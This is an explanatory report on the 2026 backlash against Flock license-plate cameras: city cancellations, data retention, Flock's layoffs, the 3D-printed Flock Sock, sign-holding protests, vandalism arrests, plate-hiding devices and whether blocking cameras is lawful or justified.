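Some cities are dropping Flock without switching to another company. Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its Flock cameras on August 26 and said it would not hire a replacement. Columbus will stop using plate readers altogether when its contract expires. Albany, California, considered a contract with Motorola for fewer cameras, but the council rejected it on September 8, three days before the Flock contract ended, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026).

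Many other cities have moved to rival plate-reader companies, as Cox reported in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* (2026). Nobody seems to have counted how many. Secure Justice's tracker lists the date, the agency and the type of decision, but not what replaced the cameras.

A city that changes vendors may get better contract terms, but its officers could still misuse the new system. The Florida deputy accused of putting an actress on a watch list used a rival system, and so did Michael McSherry, the Pennsylvania officer convicted of stalking his wife. The city may also lose Flock's new mandatory controls unless the new vendor has similar ones.

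Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, argues that cancellations weaken Flock's network by leaving the remaining agencies fewer cameras to search. The logic is sound, but the network showed little sign of shrinking by the autumn. One researcher's dataset still showed more than 123,000 Flock cameras in service in late September. Some cities that left may not have taken their cameras down yet, and new customers may have offset other losses.

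A city's decision also leaves private cameras in place, because homeowners' associations and shops can keep their own contracts. Drivers in Tempe can still pass a Flock camera in a parking lot or in the next town. Home Depot is one of Flock's biggest retail customers, and a coalition of 18 Home Depot investors has warned about Flock.

### What happens to the cameras and the data

Hughes (2026), in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*, reports that Flock left cameras in service after communities canceled their contracts, and that police departments unplugged or removed them when the company ignored requests to take them down. Officials in Lincoln Park, Michigan, covered theirs with black plastic bags while the city council considered what to do. In St. Lucie County, Florida, officials couldn't find out who owned several Flock cameras, or whether anyone had access to their data.

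Plate reads already in the database should be deleted when their retention period ends, usually within 30 days, unless the city's contract provides otherwise. The Los Angeles agreement, for example, lets Flock keep data for five years. Another agency may also have saved a copy, which the city's retention limit doesn't necessarily cover. Michael De Dora of Access Now, a digital-rights group, warned Gioino about police departments pooling their Flock data in this way.

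A city that wants to stop using Flock completely would need a date for switching off the cameras, written confirmation that Flock has deleted the plate reads, and a copy of the audit logs. A woman who later suspects an officer of following her may need the logs to prove it.

### What does the public think?

Council votes and protests are a poor measure of public opinion. People who attend a hearing about Flock usually care about it already, and the dozens who spoke in Columbia were a small fraction of the city's more than 100,000 residents. No sound national poll on the company's cameras appears to exist. A useful poll would include separate questions about alerts for stolen cars and searches of where a driver has been over the past month, since many people might support one and oppose the other.

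### The effect on Flock's business

Flock said in August that it had gained about ten new city partnerships in 2026 for every one that wasn't renewed, but it didn't disclose either number. If that ratio applied to all 165 decisions that Secure Justice had logged, Flock would have gained 1,650 cities in eight months, about a third of the 5,000 communities it said used its products. Flock was probably counting fewer departures, perhaps by leaving out suspensions and contracts that cities ended early.

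*Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that the company had around 1,600 employees before a round of voluntary departures in October. After the December layoffs it would have about 1,000. Flock had also cut spending on software, travel and events, according to ABC News.

Flock blamed the layoffs on slower growth than it had expected and did not specifically cite police misuse. Its founders told staff that some of the year's challenges were "industry-wide" and others "specific to Flock." Primack and Cox plausibly link the layoffs to the controversies and the cancellations that followed, but neither shows how much revenue the company lost.

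The lost contracts alone probably can't explain cuts this deep. If each of the 300 departing governments had leased 33 cameras, as Tempe did, at about $3,000 per camera per year, together they would have paid Flock roughly $30 million a year, or about 6% of its $500 million in annual recurring revenue. The bigger loss, which cancellation trackers can't measure, may be cities that would have signed up or bought more cameras without the controversy.

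## What is the Flock Sock, and what happens when people block cameras?

The Flock Sock is a 3D-printed cover that blocks a Flock camera's view. It got a lot of press coverage in August 2026, but there is no good evidence that many people have used it. Other opponents have held signs in front of cameras, which police in one Florida city say is legal. Some have cut cameras down, smashed them or shot them, and many of those people face felony charges.

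### A cover against sunburn

The sock comes from a designer on MakerWorld, a website where people share files for 3D printers. *3D-Printed Flock Sock Covers Flock Cameras* (Frank, 2026), a Jalopnik article, gives the designer's name as both Squidlink and SquidInk. SquidInk is more likely, since it makes a pun about blinding a camera and a capital "I" is easy to mistake for an "l."

According to the listing, the sock protects cameras from "the harmful radiation of the sun." The designer says residents should help keep "these valuable civil servants from getting a bad sunburn." This is plainly a joke, because the same listing presents the sock as an alternative to ramming a camera with a car. Jalopnik reports that the listing also calls the cover "100% non-permanent" and suggests that users will avoid the "troublesome labels" the government might apply to a vandal.

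TechRadar covered the sock on August 14, the day after Langley announced Flock's new controls. Tom's Hardware's *3D-printing enthusiast creates 'Flock Sock' to blind controversial cameras, shares design* followed on August 16, and Frank's article on August 22. The design was still online then, but no later report appears to say whether MakerWorld kept it up.

None of these articles describes anyone putting a sock on a camera or gives the number of downloads. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, reviewed local news coverage for NPR and found that people had stolen cameras, sawed them down, hit them with cars, shot them and covered them in paint and stickers. She doesn't mention socks, but some people may have used one without making the local news, since it does no damage and comes off easily. The articles about the sock are evidence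 of interest in the idea, but they don't show that many people have covered cameras.

### Holding up a sign

Carl Gunn, 77, blocks cameras without touching them. On some Saturdays he sits in a lawn chair beside a road in the Tampa Bay area and uses a long pole to hold a sign reading "Down with the Flock" in front of the lens. WUSF's *'Don't be following me'* (2026) reports that he became interested in the cameras after finding one that somebody had cut down lying on the ground. ClickOrlando's *'DOWN WITH THE FLOCK'* (2026) reports that the St. Petersburg police confirmed his protest is legal.

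Brady O'Rourke does the same a few times a week in Crystal, Minnesota. He was inspired by a man in Florida, probably Gunn. "I don't want to pay to be surveilled," he told Anderson. Some drivers wave or honk at him.

The camera works again as soon as either man goes home, so they hardly reduce the number of plate reads. They do get drivers to notice cameras that many would otherwise overlook, which Gunn says is his aim.

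### Damaged cameras and arrests

Anderson found reports of vandalized Flock cameras in at least 36 states by August 21. No national total of damaged cameras appears to exist, but even a thousand would be less than 1% of the 120,000 that Flock says it has. The local effect can be much larger. In Winona, Minnesota, thieves cut down and took all eight of the city's cameras between July 29 and August 1, and the police decided not to replace them.

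The table lists some cases from FOX 4's *Map*, a state-by-state record of incidents, and one from the Florida news site Get The Coast. None of these reports includes a conviction.

| Place | Date in 2026 | Alleged act | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocatello, Idaho | July 7 | Driving a truck into two cameras outside a Lowe's store | Felony malicious injury to property, and failing to report a crash |
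| Blount County, Tennessee | July 14 to 22 | Shooting four cameras | Felony vandalism |
| Faribault, Minnesota | July 27 | Stealing a camera | Theft, property damage and interfering with emergency communications |
| DuPage County, Illinois | Charges on July 28 | Three men stealing and vandalizing five cameras | Felony theft and felony criminal damage |
| Apache Junction, Arizona | August 8 | Using a truck to tilt a camera toward the sky | Felony criminal damage, by the man's own account |
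| Destin, Florida | August 16 | Damaging a camera | Felony criminal mischief |

The Tennessee suspect, Adam Heimerman, is an independent candidate for Congress. The sheriff's office alleges that one of the cameras he shot was near a church with worshipers inside. Heimerman would not discuss the details with The Washington Post, but he said people act this way when they "no longer feel like they're being heard." The Philadelphia Inquirer published the Post's article as *Americans are destroying license-plate cameras as surveillance backlash grows* (2026).

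In Suffolk, Virginia, Air Force engineer Jeffrey Sovern is accused of disabling 13 cameras. Jalopnik's *Air Force Engineer Took Down 13 Flock Cameras* reports that he believes they violate the Fourth Amendment. That belief would not normally be a defense to a property charge, even if a court agreed with him.

In at least one case, a man allegedly assaulted a contractor who was replacing a vandalized camera for Flock in Palm Desert, California. The allegation appears in *Riverside County man arrested for allegedly vandalizing Flock camera, assaulting contractor*, an item on the site of MCAC, a Maryland police intelligence center.

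Police have used the cameras to find people suspected of damaging them. In Waterford, Michigan, detectives investigating damage to several cameras in February found that one had photographed the suspect's vehicle and plate. WSB-TV's *20-year-old accused of damaging 2 Flock cameras at metro Atlanta park* (2026) reports that other cameras led police to a suspect in Cobb County, Georgia, in the autumn. He faces four charges.

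After thieves took several Flock cameras in Oviedo, Florida, police set a trap by putting up 3D-printed replicas and watching them for four nights. They arrested Evan Meyer, 24, who allegedly smashed one. He told them that nearby surveillance cameras felt like a "constant eye" on him, according to WDBO's *Man arrested in Oviedo for smashing fake police Flock camera*. The police chief compared the plan to a drug operation. The police were trying to solve real thefts, though 404 Media's *Man Charged With 3 Felonies for Breaking 3D Printed Decoy Flock Camera* makes the result sound absurd. Still, the decoy could not record plates, so breaking it did not deprive investigators of a lead.

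Police are also trying to anticipate vandalism. One bulletin described in 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* listed seven incidents in Florida and predicted more as online calls to destroy plate readers increased. Other bulletins linked such calls to the DeFlock movement. Vandalism gives police a reason to monitor even the movement's lawful campaigners, who are only organizing protests.

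### Devices that hide a car's own plate

Some drivers would rather hide their plates than interfere with a camera. *YouTuber Invents Device That Hides License Plates From Flock Cameras* (Hughes, 2026) describes a gadget from the YouTube channel Studio Hotrods that obscures a plate only as the car passes a camera. Others have tried patterns, such as the whole-car wrap described in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026). *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) surveys plate covers and AI-generated camouflage.

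Officers can also search Flock by a car's description, so they may still find a car whose plate is hidden. A striking wrap might even make the car easier to find. No independent test appears to show that these products work reliably on the road.

Tag covers can also put a driver in danger. According to a July 2026 headline on the Institute for Justice website, police held a York man at gunpoint after an incorrect Flock hit, and the sheriff blamed an illegal tag cover. The sheriff had an obvious interest in blaming the driver. The officers should have checked the plate before drawing their guns, though an obscured plate is harder to check.

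### What the law treats differently

Damaging a camera is the clearest offense, because the camera belongs to somebody else, and it is still an offense when the camera no longer works. The sheriff's office in Okaloosa County, Florida, switched off its Flock cameras on September 1 after the state revoked permits for plate readers, then warned that people who destroyed the cameras would still face charges.

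The law is less clear about covering a camera. If the cover causes no damage, prosecutors may struggle to prove a charge that requires damage. But Reaves Legal's *Think before you touch that Flock camera* explains that Texas's criminal mischief law, Penal Code section 28.03, also applies to tampering that causes financial loss or substantial inconvenience. Police who lose the use of a camera could claim both. FindLaw, a legal-information site, describes both vandalizing and tampering with Flock cameras as illegal.

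In the closest case, police in Smithtown, New York, arrested a man in 2016 on a charge of criminal tampering after he allegedly put plastic bags over two red-light cameras, the Associated Press (2016) reported. A plastic bag is as removable as a Flock Sock, so the designer's hint that a removable cover avoids legal trouble is bad advice. Jalopnik doubts that creating the Flock Sock file is itself a crime, but notes that its writers aren't lawyers.

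Gunn's sign differs from a sock because he never touches the camera. But the St. Petersburg police did not publish a legal analysis, and their answer doesn't bind police elsewhere. A protester could still break the law by standing in traffic or trespassing to reach a camera.

A driver who hides her own plate isn't tampering with Flock's property, but states generally require drivers to keep their plates readable so that police and witnesses can identify cars. Charles (2026), in *YouTuber Invents Device That Makes License Plates Disappear When Passing Flock Cameras*, says the YouTube gadget raises "serious legal questions." A driver whose device hides the plate only near cameras would also find it difficult to claim that the plate was unreadable by accident.

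### When officials cover the cameras

Some cities have put bags over their own cameras. *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Dayton, Ohio, covered all 72 of its fixed cameras after finding more than 7,000 immigration-related searches by outside agencies. The city said the cameras were already off and the bags were meant to reassure residents. But 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reports that police weren't sure the cameras were inactive, and that the city didn't seem to know whether it could take them down.

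Verona, Wisconsin, had a similar problem with three cameras that its council had voted to stop using. Flock told city employees not to remove them, and a Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable them remotely. The city covered them with bags until Flock took them away. Flock blamed the confusion on Verona's decision to let the contract expire instead of canceling it early, according to 404 Media's *Flock 'Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment'*. That may explain the paperwork, but not why the cameras stayed up for weeks after the city asked Flock to remove them.

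In Evanston, Illinois, Flock removed its cameras after the city ended its contract in August 2025. The city says the company then reinstalled them without permission. Evanston sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras before Flock removed them for good, according to Jalopnik's *Unsure With How To Cancel Service, City Officials Are Covering Flock Cameras*. An Illinois college also covered its cameras after Flock refused to remove them, but unidentified workers kept uncovering them, according to *Illinois College Covers Flock Cameras After Company Refuses To Remove Them* (Charles, 2026).

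Residents don't have a city's authority to stop its surveillance program, so these cases don't give them permission to cover cameras themselves. The cases do show that covering a camera can be reasonable and harmless when people with that authority decide to do it.

### Is blocking a camera justified?

Supporters argue that nobody asked drivers for their consent. The right-wing commentator Tucker Carlson has called the vandals "sober, decent patriot Americans" and said that "no one asked their permission" to record them. A driver from another town can't vote for the council that installed the cameras. On this view, putting a removable cover on a camera is a mild form of civil disobedience, since it stops the recording without destroying anything.

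Langley says people with concerns should take them to their city council. He told NPR that the vandals are "being amped up" and may not realize they are committing a felony. A Flock spokesperson told Axios that damaging the cameras "puts communities at risk" because investigators can lose leads (*Northeast Ohio's Flock fight escalates*, 2026). Most cameras would miss nothing important in most hours, but nobody covering one can know in advance which hours matter. In the Tennessee abduction that Langley described in April, the detective got the plate he needed from a single nearby camera.

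Taxpayers also pay for the police time spent on stakeouts and investigations, and depending on the contract, they may pay for replacement cameras.

Langley's advice about councils has become more persuasive as nearly 300 state and local governments dropped Flock in 2026, mostly without anyone having to break a camera. Heimerman's Republican opponent, Representative Tim Burchett, introduced a bill in August to ban federal spending on the cameras. A council vote also gives residents who want plate readers a say, which the thieves in Winona did not do.

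Going through the council can be slow, and it doesn't reach cameras that belong to a store or a homeowners' association. Those limits are a reason to change the law or boycott the store, but a weak reason to cut down a camera pole.

Covering a camera with a sock is easier to defend than sawing one down, but it isn't a very good example of civil disobedience either. People who practice civil disobedience usually act openly and accept the legal consequences to show how seriously they take the cause. Someone who covers a camera at night and leaves does neither. Gunn, by contrast, sits beside his sign in daylight, explains himself to reporters and leaves the camera working when he goes home.
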